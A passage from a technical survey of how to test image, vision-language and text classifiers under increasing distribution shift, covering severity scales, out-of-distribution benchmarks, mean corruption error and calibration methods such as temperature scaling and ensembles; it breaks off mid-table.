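A tester can also set the levels by difficulty. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tuned the levels so that accuracy would fall gradually from near-perfect to chance, with either people or a particular image network at chance on the top level. This makes the steps closer to equal in difficulty, but only for the people or network they were tuned on. At the top level of any severity scale, the corruption may have destroyed the evidence for the right answer. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because it often hides the object. Keeping that level is reasonable to test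 whether confidence drops when nobody could know the answer, but low accuracy there is hardly evidence of a poor classifier.

### Measuring distance from the training data

A tester can order outliers by distance when no setting, such as blur strength, controls their severity. Examples include photographs from a new hospital and cartoons. The distance can be measured either between whole data sets or from one input to the training data.

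The textbook measure for two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $P$ is the distribution of the test inputs and $Q$ that of the training inputs,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution is zero when the two are identical. Suppose 90% of the training photographs show daylight, 10% show night, and we ignore all other differences. A test set with half of each has a divergence of 0.51, and one with only night photographs has 2.30. If the training set had no night photographs, any in the test set would make the divergence infinite, and the test set could not be placed on a severity axis.

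Real images are harder, because the formula requires the probability of every possible image. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) tested a network that estimates these probabilities. In some settings, it detected out-of-distribution images less accurately than guessing. They suspect that its estimates are good only near the training data, but a severity scale requires good estimates far from that data.

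A common substitute is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The tester passes both sets of images through a network, takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features, and computes

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) report an FID of about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test images, and about 50 between the validation images and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs of familiar classes chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Li and colleagues report an FID of about 40 between ImageNet-C and LAION, a very large collection of web images, and about 70 between their own distorted images and LAION. They computed FID with features from a different network, so their 70 can't be compared with the 50 for ImageNet-A.

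Both distances also depend on the proportion of outliers, not just their severity. In the daylight example, the night photographs in the two test sets are equally dark, and the sets differ only in how many they contain. A tester who plots a distance between data sets on the horizontal axis has to keep the proportion fixed, or the curve will combine the effects of severity and proportion.

Distances for single inputs avoid that problem. The tester can use the distance to the nearest training examples, or the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each feature normally varies:

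$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

If a photograph differs from the average cat by 5 units on some feature, its distance is 5 standard deviations when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but 0.5 when the standard deviation is 10. The tester then groups the test inputs by distance and plots accuracy and confidence for each group.

The values used to compute a distance matter more than the formula. Shafaei and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance on raw pixels detected out-of-distribution images about as well as any other method when images had only 784 pixel values, but its accuracy quickly approached chance on larger images. Image size was not the only reason, since the distance worked better on a collection with 27,648 values per image than on a more varied one with 12,288.

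Network features represent an input with fewer numbers but can leave out what makes it an outlier. The cat, chicken and dog classifier has learned features that separate those three classes, and a bicycle's features may be very close to those of dogs. If the features come from the classifier being tested, the severity scale also changes between classifiers.

### Sorting new classes by confidence

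New classes are the hardest inputs to order by severity. If a classifier knows only cats, chickens and dogs, it isn't obvious whether a wolf or a bicycle is further from those classes. The wolf will probably mislead the classifier more, because it looks like a dog. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) orders new classes by how much they mislead a classifier that knows ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. The more confident the classifier is on a new class, the more severe that class is for it.

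1. They take new classes from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 20,000 further classes. They remove any that overlap with the known 1,000, such as "bear" (because "brown bear" is known) and "pool table" (because its photographs also show pool balls).
2. They draw 200 images of each remaining class and set 50 aside for testing.
3. They run the classifier on the other 150, the estimation images, and average its confidence. This average is the severity score of the class.
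4. They sort the classes from the lowest score to the highest and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list, one place at a time.
5. They take the windows at the 0th, 10th, 20th and every further tenth percentile as levels 0 to 10.
6. At each level, they measure how well confidence separates the 50 test images per class from ImageNet's ordinary validation images, using AUROC.

If 10,000 classes remained after filtering, level 0 would contain classes 1 to 1,000 in the sorted list, level 1 would contain classes 901 to 1,900, and level 10 would contain classes 9,001 to 10,000. Level 5 is the middle of the range, so a tester can treat it as typical difficulty.

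The separate test images matter because, with only 150 images, some classes get a high average partly by luck. Measuring AUROC on those same images would make the top level look harder than it is.

Galil and colleagues tested 525 ImageNet classifiers this way. AUROC fell with severity for all of them and was close to chance (0.5) at level 10. The vision transformer ViT-L/32-384 performed best at every level. One of the hardest classes was the viceroy butterfly, which looks almost exactly like the monarch, a known class. Every classifier labeled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

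Some of the other results would not show up in a single average. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, beat 96% of the other models on mean AUROC over all levels, but at level 10 its best version was below the median. Galil and colleagues suggest that CLIP confuses classes with similar names, such as "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly". For ViT-L/32-384, an alternative confidence score called ODIN improved AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10. For some other classifiers, ODIN made detection worse.

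Their scale was partly a response to ImageNet-O, an earlier set of new-class images with only one level of difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues had built it by taking photographs of classes outside the usual 1,000, keeping those to which ResNet-50 gave high confidence, and choosing 2,000 clear ones by hand. The resulting set was hard for many networks, but it was unfair to ResNet-50. In tests by Galil and colleagues, all the other models did better on it than ResNet-50, and many did quite well. ResNet-50's low score is largely a result of how the set was made, so ResNet-50 is a poor baseline for claims of progress on ImageNet-O.

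### Comparing classifiers on a model-relative scale

Sorting outlier classes by the classifier's confidence is largely circular as a way to measure the slope, because the same confidence is then used to detect them. The classifier does worst on the classes at the top of the order, so a downward curve is almost guaranteed and isn't a discovery about the classifier.

Sorting the classes by severity is less of a problem for interpreting the height of the curve. If confidence were pure noise, sorting would have no effect on the separate test images, and their curve would be flat at 0.5. How high the curve starts and how soon it approaches chance are therefore real findings. However, "near chance at level 10" describes 1,000 classes picked for being misleading. It is neither an average over new classes nor a worst case, since a deliberate search could find even more misleading inputs.

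Comparison between classifiers is the harder problem. Each classifier gets its own test, and "level 5" can mean quite different classes for two of them. Most new classes, in fact, appeared at every level for at least one of the 525. Galil and colleagues reply that it is fairer to test each model on what is hard for it, as one would test a fish on climbing and a monkey on swimming. They also give an argument for level 10. Let $Z$ be the hardest classes for classifier A and $K$ the hardest for classifier B, and suppose A scores higher on $Z$ than B does on $K$. Since $Z$ is the hardest set for A, A must do at least as well on $K$. Therefore

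$$\text{AUROC}(A,K)\ \ge\ \text{AUROC}(A,Z)\ >\ \text{AUROC}(B,K)$$

and A beats B on the same classes, $K$. A mirror-image argument covers level 0.

The argument holds only if the classes with the highest mean confidence also have the lowest AUROC, which need not be true. Suppose half the ordinary photographs get a confidence of 0.6 and half get 0.9. A new class whose images all get 0.65 has an AUROC of 0.5. Another class, with half its images at 0.55 and half at 0.85, has a higher mean confidence (0.70) but is easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.75. With averages over 1,000 classes, the orders by mean confidence and by AUROC probably agree fairly well.

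Even if the argument were exact, it would show only that A is better on B's hardest classes, and B could still be far better on A's hardest classes. The argument also doesn't apply to levels 1 to 9. A tester who has to choose between two classifiers can avoid these problems by testing both on both lists.

The rankings of the 525 models were mostly stable. The rank correlation between level 0 and level 5 was 0.85, and Galil and colleagues conclude that a few levels are usually enough for choosing a model. Rankings at the top of the scale differed more, with a correlation of only 0.38 between level 0 and level 10 and 0.58 between level 5 and level 10. Rankings at the easy levels are therefore a poor guide to rankings at the hard ones, which matters for medical uses, where look-alike classes may be the main worry.

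Another option is to measure difficulty using a group of other models. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, average the class probabilities from an ensemble of networks, take the entropy of the result, and average that over the course of training. The score is high for images on which the networks are unsure or disagree, and computing it requires no labels. On CIFAR-10's own test images the mean score was 0.36 and accuracy was 83%. On CINIC-10, a noisier collection with the same ten classes, the mean was 0.64 and accuracy was 57%. Two collections in between were narrowly misordered, since the one with the slightly lower score (0.54 against 0.55) also had slightly lower accuracy (69% against 71%). Such a scale is the same for every classifier under test, but it will still be hardest on classifiers that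 resemble the ensemble, much as ImageNet-O is on ResNet-50. Including several kinds of network in the ensemble should reduce that effect.

### Checking that confidence falls along the scale

Once the inputs are in order, a basic check is whether mean confidence falls at each step. *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin et al., 2023) measures this with Spearman's rank correlation between the strength of a change to the inputs and mean confidence. A value of −1 means that confidence falls at every step, and 0 means no overall trend. The paper uses ranks rather than slopes because confidence measures have different scales, and a steeper fall isn't necessarily better.

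The table gives their results for ResNet-50's ordinary softmax confidence on everyday objects (Caltech-101), birds and cars. The sign for darkening is reversed here so that −1 is the desired value in every row.

| Change | Everyday objects | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Darkening | −0.98 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Rotation from 0° to 180° | −0.30 | −0.95 | −0.76 |
| Noise | 0.05 | −0.24 | −0.29 |

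Softmax confidence clearly fails the monotonicity check for noise on one network, but on another, VGG-19, it had a correlation of −1.00 with noise on the same bird images. Monotonicity therefore needs to be checked separately for each network. Some alternative measures move steadily in the wrong direction. One counts how many of the network's internal values stay within the range seen in training, and on ResNet-50 this count rose with every increase in blur.

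Rotating an image further may not always make it harder to classify. An upside-down car still has a car's symmetry, and Xu-Darme and colleagues' own confidence measure rose again for cars near 180°. Confidence should rise when an input becomes easier, so it helps to plot accuracy against rotation angle before concluding that the confidence measure is faulty.

A strong rank correlation is also weak evidence. If confidence falls slightly at each level, from 0.93 to 0.92 over five levels, its correlation with severity is −1, even if accuracy collapses over the same levels. The correlation can also stay strong when confidence rises between two levels. If mean confidence at levels 1 to 5 is 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.60, the correlation is still −0.9. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, raise the same concern about rank correlations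 in a related problem, predicting which trained networks will lose the most accuracy on corrupted images. They then count wrongly ordered pairs separately for each training setting. A tester can similarly list each step at which confidence rises, separately for each corruption and class.

### Testing on outliers that played no part in tuning

An outlier detector usually has something to tune, even if it is only the confidence threshold below which it rejects an input, and the tester needs some outliers to tune it on. If the test uses the same kind of outlier, the result will probably overstate how well the detector handles other kinds. For example, a detector tuned on cartoons may learn to recognise flat colours and black outlines, which would not help it detect photographs of bicycles.

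The OD-test of Shafaei and colleagues uses three data sets to prevent this. The classifier trains on the first, called the source. The method under test then sets its threshold, or any other parameters, by separating held-out source images from outliers in the second data set. The final step measures how accurately the method separates new source images from outliers in the third data set, which was not used to fit it. The OD-test repeats this procedure for every compatible combination of data sets and averages the results. Half the images in each test are outliers, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

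They ran each method on 308 such triplets and on 46 ordinary pairs, in which the tuning and test outliers came from the same set. The difference was most striking for a network trained directly to tell source images from outliers, which was nearly perfect on pairs but only 68% accurate when the test outliers came from a third set. In general, the more freedom a method had to fit its tuning outliers, the more the two-set test overstated its accuracy. ODIN, the best method on larger images, still averaged below 80%.

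Xu-Darme and colleagues saw something similar with a detector called FSSD, whose settings depend on sample outliers. With everyday objects as the ordinary images and birds as the outliers, its AUROC was 95.0% when they tuned it on birds and 28.6% when they tuned it on cars. The second figure is far worse than guessing. (The everyday objects include some birds and cars, so the sets are not fully separate, but that was equally true both times.)

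The OD-test still requires someone to choose the outliers by picking a collection of data sets. A collection of handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs may contain nothing like the inputs a classifier receives in use. The OD-test also has no severity scale, but it is easy to combine with one, since a tester can tune on one kind of outlier and draw the severity curve for another.

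### Recent benchmarks and classifiers trained on the web

Two further problems have become more important as classifiers have improved. First, images chosen as outliers may contain a known class. If a classifier confidently names a dog that really is in the picture, its answer counts as a mistake. Such images tend to collect at the top of a scale sorted by confidence, so they may explain some of the poor detection at level 10. Second, outliers from a separate source may differ from the in-distribution images in style or image quality, so a detector can identify them without using any information about the object.

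Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, looked for outliers inside ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project had rechecked all 50,000 images and failed to assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Trained annotators reviewed these with help from AI-written descriptions and reverse image search, and kept an image only if they could agree on what it showed. They found 655 images of classes outside the 1,000 and another 962 that contained a known class. The earlier project had explicitly marked 474 images as outside the 1,000 classes, but 42% of those contained a known one.

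The resulting test is very hard. Rozumnyi and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass, then count how many new-class images also pass. That share was at least 51% for every combination of classifier and detector. Detectors based on Mahalanobis distance did best for six of the eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, but at best they still let through 64.4% of the outliers. These images are evidently not far from the training data in feature space. However, they are unusual outliers, because people mistook them for known classes when ImageNet was put together. The figures therefore apply to new-class images that are easily confused with known classes, not to new classes in general.

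A classifier pretrained on much of the web may already have seen the test material, or something like it. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar images. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a network handles unfamiliar inputs well, or only that it was trained on similar corruptions, such as blur. Their replacement benchmark, LAION-C, uses six distortions that they expected to be rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles that are themselves small pictures, or cutting it into bent vertical lines. Among nine networks pretrained on LAION, scores varied more on LAION-C than on the usual benchmarks, with a standard deviation of about 27% compared with 10%.

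Li and colleagues also cite the low scores as evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar to the networks. Low scores alone are weak evidence, since a distortion can be hard simply because it destroys information. The larger FID is better evidence. A classifier that works well on images with bent vertical lines may also be no better in fog. If the classifier will be used in fog, an ImageNet-C curve is still useful, even if the network has been trained on plenty of foggy images.

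A new class still counts as an outlier if the classifier saw it in pretraining, because the definition depends only on which answers the classifier can give. But the classifier may separate bicycles from animals because it learned about bicycles in pretraining, and the test is then weak evidence of how it handles objects it has never seen. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that ImageNet-O becomes trivial for a model trained on the larger collection that ImageNet-O's images came from. The same concern applies to the scale of Galil and colleagues, because their new classes come from ImageNet-21k. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved detection most at levels 0 to 3.

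*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) recommends testing CLIP-like models on specialised images, such as pathology slides and satellite pictures, since common objects will overlap with what CLIP has seen. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead made the test conditions more realistic, and found that CLIP-based detectors did significantly worse under covariate shift and on data closer to real use. Neither approach can prove that a web-trained model has never seen something similar. The next best option is to state what each classifier was trained on, as Rozumnyi and colleagues do. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, let through 80.2% of their outliers with its best detector, while a network pretrained on about 1.7 billion images let through 64.4%.

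## How reliability changes as severity rises

As inputs become more degraded, accuracy falls and confidence usually falls more slowly, so overconfidence grows with severity. Experiments on photographs, satellite images, medical images and text have all shown this pattern, but the size of the effect varies widely with the kind of damage. For example, a model can be almost unaffected by blur but fail on dark images. A robustness curve, which plots a measure of reliability against severity, should therefore show a separate line for each kind of damage before any averaging.

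### Making a robustness curve

For the cat, chicken and dog classifier, a tester could proceed as follows.

1. Finish training and recalibrating the classifier, then change nothing more. Refitting it at each level would give results for several classifiers instead of a curve for one.
2. Copy a labelled test set once for each kind of damage at each level. Blur, fog and noise at five levels make 15 damaged copies, and the original is level 0.
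3. Run the classifier on every copy and compute accuracy, mean confidence minus accuracy, and AUROC.
4. For each measure, draw one line per kind of damage, with severity on the horizontal axis.
5. Add the mean over all kinds of damage, and show the spread around it at each level, for example the quartiles and the extremes.

The last step matters because the mean may not match the classifier's accuracy on any one type of corruption. If, at level 3, the classifier gets 90% of blurred photographs right, 70% of foggy ones and 20% of noisy ones, its mean accuracy is 60%, which is 10 points below its accuracy on foggy photographs and 40 points above its accuracy on noisy ones.

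### Mean corruption error

The best-known summary of a set of robustness curves is the mean corruption error (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C. It is the average of a classifier's corruption errors (its errors relative to AlexNet's) over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, meaning its errors averaged about 77% of AlexNet's, not that it got 77% of the images wrong.

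A classifier can score well on mCE just by being accurate to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative version, which subtracts the error on clean images:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Suppose fog raises one classifier's error from 10% to 40% and another's from 35% to 45%. The first still makes fewer errors in fog, but it has lost three times as much accuracy. On the relative measure, robustness did not improve from AlexNet to ResNet, although error on clean images fell from 43.5% with AlexNet to 23.9% with ResNet-50. mCE fell because accuracy improved in general.

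Averaging over corruptions hides a good deal. In the table, the last four columns are corruption errors, and lower is better.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Brightness | Fog | Glass blur | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 68 | 75 | 98 | 102 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 69 | 78 | 91 | 80 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 57 | 66 | 89 | 77 |

ResNet-18 has a lower mCE than VGG-19, but about a third of the difference comes from pixelation alone. VGG-19 does slightly better on foggy, bright, and clean images. Someone who expects foggy photographs and no pixelated ones would therefore pick the wrong network if they relied on mCE.

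Averaging over severity levels hides how quickly errors increase with severity. If classifier A's error rates at the five levels of fog are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and classifier B's are 10, 15, 25, 60 and 90%, both sets add up to 200, so their corruption errors are equal. Yet B is much better than A in light fog and much worse in thick fog. The mCE also leaves out confidence, as accuracy does.

### Seven methods under increasing shift

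Ovadia and colleagues were the first to measure on a large scale how calibration changes with severity. They compared seven ways of getting probabilities from a neural network.

| Method | How it produces probabilities |
|---|---|
| Plain softmax | One pass through one network |
| Temperature scaling | The same, with the scores divided by a constant fitted on ordinary held-out data |
| Dropout | Averages many passes through one network, with different random units switched off each time |
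| Ensemble | Averages 10 networks trained separately from different random starting weights |
| Stochastic variational inference (SVI) | Learns a distribution for each weight instead of one value, and averages over random draws |
| Last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI (two methods) | Apply the same ideas to the final layer only, which costs much less |

The first experiments rotated handwritten digits or slid them sideways by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for every method, but the Brier scores differed more. SVI had the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits, but under strong shift it had the best Brier score by a wide margin, because it was less confident and much less often confidently wrong. Temperature scaling did worse under shift than nearly every method except plain softmax.

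In their main experiment, Ovadia and colleagues used a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They applied 16 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity, which made 80 distorted versions of each test set. They drew a box plot for each method at each level, showing the results across the 16 distortions. The box covers the middle half of the results, and the bars run from the best result to the worst.

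Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. The next table gives quartiles of the expected calibration error (ECE) across all distorted versions of the test data.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
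| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling was better than plain softmax throughout. On CIFAR-10, it beat the ensemble at the lower quartile, but at the upper quartile its error was 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble. Testing only mild distortions would therefore have led to the wrong choice of method.

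An ensemble of 10 networks is a much bigger model than a single network, so size alone might explain its success. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in single networks, and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong shift. When they varied the size of the ensemble, results kept improving up to 50 networks, but five gave most of the benefit, though running five takes five times as much compute as running one.

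The ranking was less clear on other data. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, severity increased as more of the category labels in the input were replaced with random ones. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE to 0.113, from 0.097 for plain softmax, while dropout had the lowest at 0.085 and the ensemble had 0.100. The ensemble had the best Brier score over most of the range, but dropout overtook it once more than 60% of the labels were random. SVI, which did best on digits, was hard to get working on ImageNet. Rankings from small, easy datasets evidently don't predict rankings on larger ones well.

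### Why temperature scaling wears off

An example with two classes shows why the calibration error left after temperature scaling grows with severity. Suppose a classifier scores its top class 3 points above the other on sharp photographs and is right on 82% of them. Its confidence is 0.95, which is too high. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.82, which matches the accuracy.

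Suppose the lead shrinks to 2 points and accuracy drops to 60% on blurred photographs. Scaling would lower confidence from 0.88 to 0.73, which is still 0.13 too high. Calibrating confidence on the blurred photographs would require a temperature of about 4.9, which can't be determined from the sharp photographs. No single temperature suits both sets, because using 4.9 everywhere would lower confidence on the sharp photographs to 0.65 while their accuracy stayed at 82%.

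Disagreement among an ensemble's members can provide some information about the shift. If three networks each give a sharp photograph a probability of 0.9 for cat, the average is 0.9. If one of them classifies a blurred photograph as a dog and gives cat only 0.05, while the other two stay at 0.9, the average for cat falls to 0.62. When all the members make the same mistake with high confidence, averaging does not lower that confidence.

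### Later tests on real shifts and satellite images

Most of these findings have held up, with qualifications. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on shifts that occur in practice, such as a different mammography scanner, a different way of staining tissue samples and wildlife cameras in new places. These tests have no severity axis because differences like the one between two scanners can't be increased in steps. They compare only ordinary and shifted conditions, so they can show whether a method helps but not at what severity it stops helping.

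Networks fine-tuned from foundation models, which are pretrained on large and varied image collections, were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both ordinary and shifted data. Ensembling was still among the most effective ways to improve calibration, and ensembles of fine-tuned networks gave the best results overall. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that recalibrating each member before averaging works better than recalibrating the ensemble afterwards. This is probably because averaging lowers the ensemble's confidence, and a correction fitted to ordinary data afterwards partly reverses that.

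For a single network, the most effective way to improve calibration under shift was to add a few images unrelated to the task, such as photographs of textures, to the data used for recalibration. This and other methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on ordinary data, the same trade-off as in the example with two temperatures. More elaborate methods designed specifically for shifted data were not necessarily better than simple ones.

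The results for satellite images are less encouraging. Lehmann and colleagues tested their 16 pretrained networks, each with its small classifier on top, under three kinds of simulated damage at five levels. Cloud, for example, covers about 20% of the pixels at level 1 and all of them at level 5. Mean accuracy over the 16 networks fell at very different rates:

| Damage | Clean | Level 3 | Level 5 |
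|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Cloud | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Sensor noise | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

As expected, accuracy was low under complete cloud cover, but confidence didn't fall to match it. Almost every network became more overconfident at each level of cloud, and by level 5 the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.32 for the best network to 0.82 for the worst.

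Temperature scaling did not improve calibration here. At cloud level 3, it changed the mean ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the networks trained on satellite and aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general-purpose ones. Ovadia and colleagues had found a partial benefit that shrank with severity. The results probably differ because the satellite classifiers were already close to calibrated on clean images (the mean ECE was below 0.04 in both groups), so the fitted temperature would have stayed near 1. Temperature scaling helps under shift mainly when a network is also overconfident on ordinary data.

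Ensembles of five helped somewhat at level 3. For one network, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.009 at level 1 and 0.026 at level 3, but raised it by 0.027 at level 5. This increase is limited evidence against ensembles because the five members were small classifiers that shared a single pretrained network. If cloud distorts the shared features, it affects all five members, so their predictions will differ little. Ovadia and colleagues instead averaged networks trained separately from start to finish. A fair test would need several full-size satellite networks, which would be expensive.

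Lehmann and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a model with built-in uncertainty, in place of the small classifier. It roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108, so it may suit only systems that often work under cloud.

The ranking of the networks also changed with severity. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. Between clean images and level 3 of cloud, τ was 0.39 for accuracy but only 0.07 for calibration, so the calibration ranking on clean images barely predicted the ranking under cloud. The calibration rankings at levels 3 and 5 agreed much better (0.72). These values are imprecise because there were only 16 networks, but the loss of agreement recurred in all three kinds of damage. Testing at one moderately severe level therefore seems much more informative about harsh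 conditions than testing on clean images.

The networks trained on satellite images may be overconfident because their internal features change little when the images are corrupted. On a scale where 1 means no change in how the features are arranged, these networks averaged 0.82 under corruption, while the general-purpose networks averaged 0.61. If the features barely change, the classifier that uses them is unlikely to lower its confidence. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and one network, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident.

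### Vision-language models in low light

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Its confidence can be measured by asking it for a number or by reading the probability it gave to each word or part of a word in its answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared these two measures as images got worse. It tested Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, which each have about two billion parameters. Each model classified 100 photographs of food by choosing the name of the dish from four options. Ferdous degraded the photographs with compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and loss of resolution, each at three levels of severity.

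Five of the six did little harm. Qwen2-VL got 99 of the 100 clean photographs right, and no fewer than 87 at any level of those five. Low light was different:

| Condition | Qwen2-VL accuracy | Qwen2-VL stated confidence | SmolVLM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Low light, level 3 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.42 |

Qwen2-VL's accuracy was still 0.92 at level 2, where the image has 30% of its original brightness. Nearly all of its drop in accuracy came between levels 2 and 3. At level 3, the image has 15% of its original brightness and added noise. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. Three levels are too few to show whether the collapse is gradual or sudden.

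Qwen2-VL's stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Its internal confidence fell by only 0.06 on the darkest images, while its accuracy fell by 0.77. SmolVLM usually gave no number, and only one of five pilot attempts produced a usable one.

The internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated number did. Under the strongest glare, where Qwen2-VL made 13 mistakes, its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.69 for the stated number. On clean images the figures were 0.92 and 0.49, but this comparison rests on a single wrong answer. Ferdous's narrow confidence intervals for it can't be right, because resampling one mistake doesn't show how a different mistake would have ranked. The glare result is better evidence, though 13 mistakes are still few. In the darkest images, with 78 mistakes, the internal confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62,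 and for SmolVLM the figure was 0.54, close to chance.

Recalibration made the model's confidence less reliable on the darkest images. Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.50 on clean images, which cut the ECE there from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 on the darkest images. The paper explains this by noting, correctly, that rescaling an almost constant number cannot add information, but the increase has a simpler cause. The model was slightly underconfident on clean images, with confidence of about 0.90 and 99% accuracy, so the fitted temperature was below 1, which raises confidence. Confidence rose from 0.90 to about 0.99 on clean images and from 0.87 to about 0.98 on the darkest ones. Correcting for underconfidence on good images will tend to worsen calibration on bad ones.

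For devices that may work in the dark, Ferdous recommends checking an image's brightness before passing it to the model. The results support that advice, at least for models of this size, but they come from one set of food photographs and one prompt per model. The prompt for Qwen2-VL may also have encouraged the constant 0.90.

### Text classifiers

The newest measurements for text concern typed decision models, which first became available in 2026. The user supplies a text, a question and a list of possible answers described in words, and the model returns a probability for each answer. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested Laya, an open model of this kind built on a pretrained language model. The test altered four sets of texts in six ways, including adding typing errors at two rates, putting everything in capital letters and deleting the second half. Most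 of these changes are separate conditions rather than steps on a single scale of severity.

Capital letters alone cut Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50%. They remove almost nothing that a human reader needs, so missing information doesn't excuse the errors, whereas it could for a photograph completely obscured by cloud. The model was recalibrated by replacing each confidence with the accuracy observed at similar confidences. The table shows the calibration error for Laya and for Maya-v1, a fine-tuned model.

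| Model | Clean text | Capitals | Capitals, recalibrated on clean text | Capitals, recalibrated on capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| Maya-v1 | 0.056 | 0.202 | 0.160 | 0.091 |

Recalibration on clean text achieved 63% of the improvement possible with capitalised examples for Laya, but only 38% for Maya-v1. Laya was badly calibrated on clean text as well, so a general correction had more to fix, much as with the image networks. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* recommends refitting whenever the source of the inputs changes, which is sound if someone can label examples from the new source.

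Training on damaged text may be the better remedy. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found that training with typing noise raised Laya's accuracy on noisy text without lowering its accuracy on clean text. High confidence did not protect against deliberately chosen errors, since one typo could change an answer that had been assigned a probability of 0.9999.

When the test questions themselves change, it is harder to tell how much of the error comes from the shift. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on easy multiple-choice science questions. Its ECE was 0.065 on new questions from the same set, 0.067 on a second science set called SciQ, 0.183 on a harder science set and 0.254 on common-sense questions. When they fine-tuned the same model directly on the harder science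 set, its ECE there was still 0.172, and training on SciQ gave 0.064 on SciQ. Almost all the error on these two sets would therefore exist without any shift, and the higher ECE on the harder set arises because the model is overconfident on those questions. Testers who move between datasets need this kind of comparison to separate the effect of shift from the effect of harder questions.

Xie and colleagues mainly propose keeping a copy of the model from early in training, when it is better calibrated, and penalising later versions for drifting from its probabilities. This reduced the ECE on the common-sense questions from 0.254 to 0.125, which was still far above the improved model's ECE of 0.017 on its own easy science questions.

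### Whether one number can stand for a curve

Some researchers combine several measures into one robustness score. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on chemistry and mathematics questions about images that were blurred, rotated, cropped or faded at four levels. Its Robustness Corruption Index is the equally weighted average of four parts, and a higher score is worse. In the formulas, $p$ marks the damaged images, $A$ is accuracy and $H$ is the entropy of the model's answers over the whole test set, which is high when the model uses all the answer letters about equally.

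| Part | Formula | Complication |
|---|---|---|
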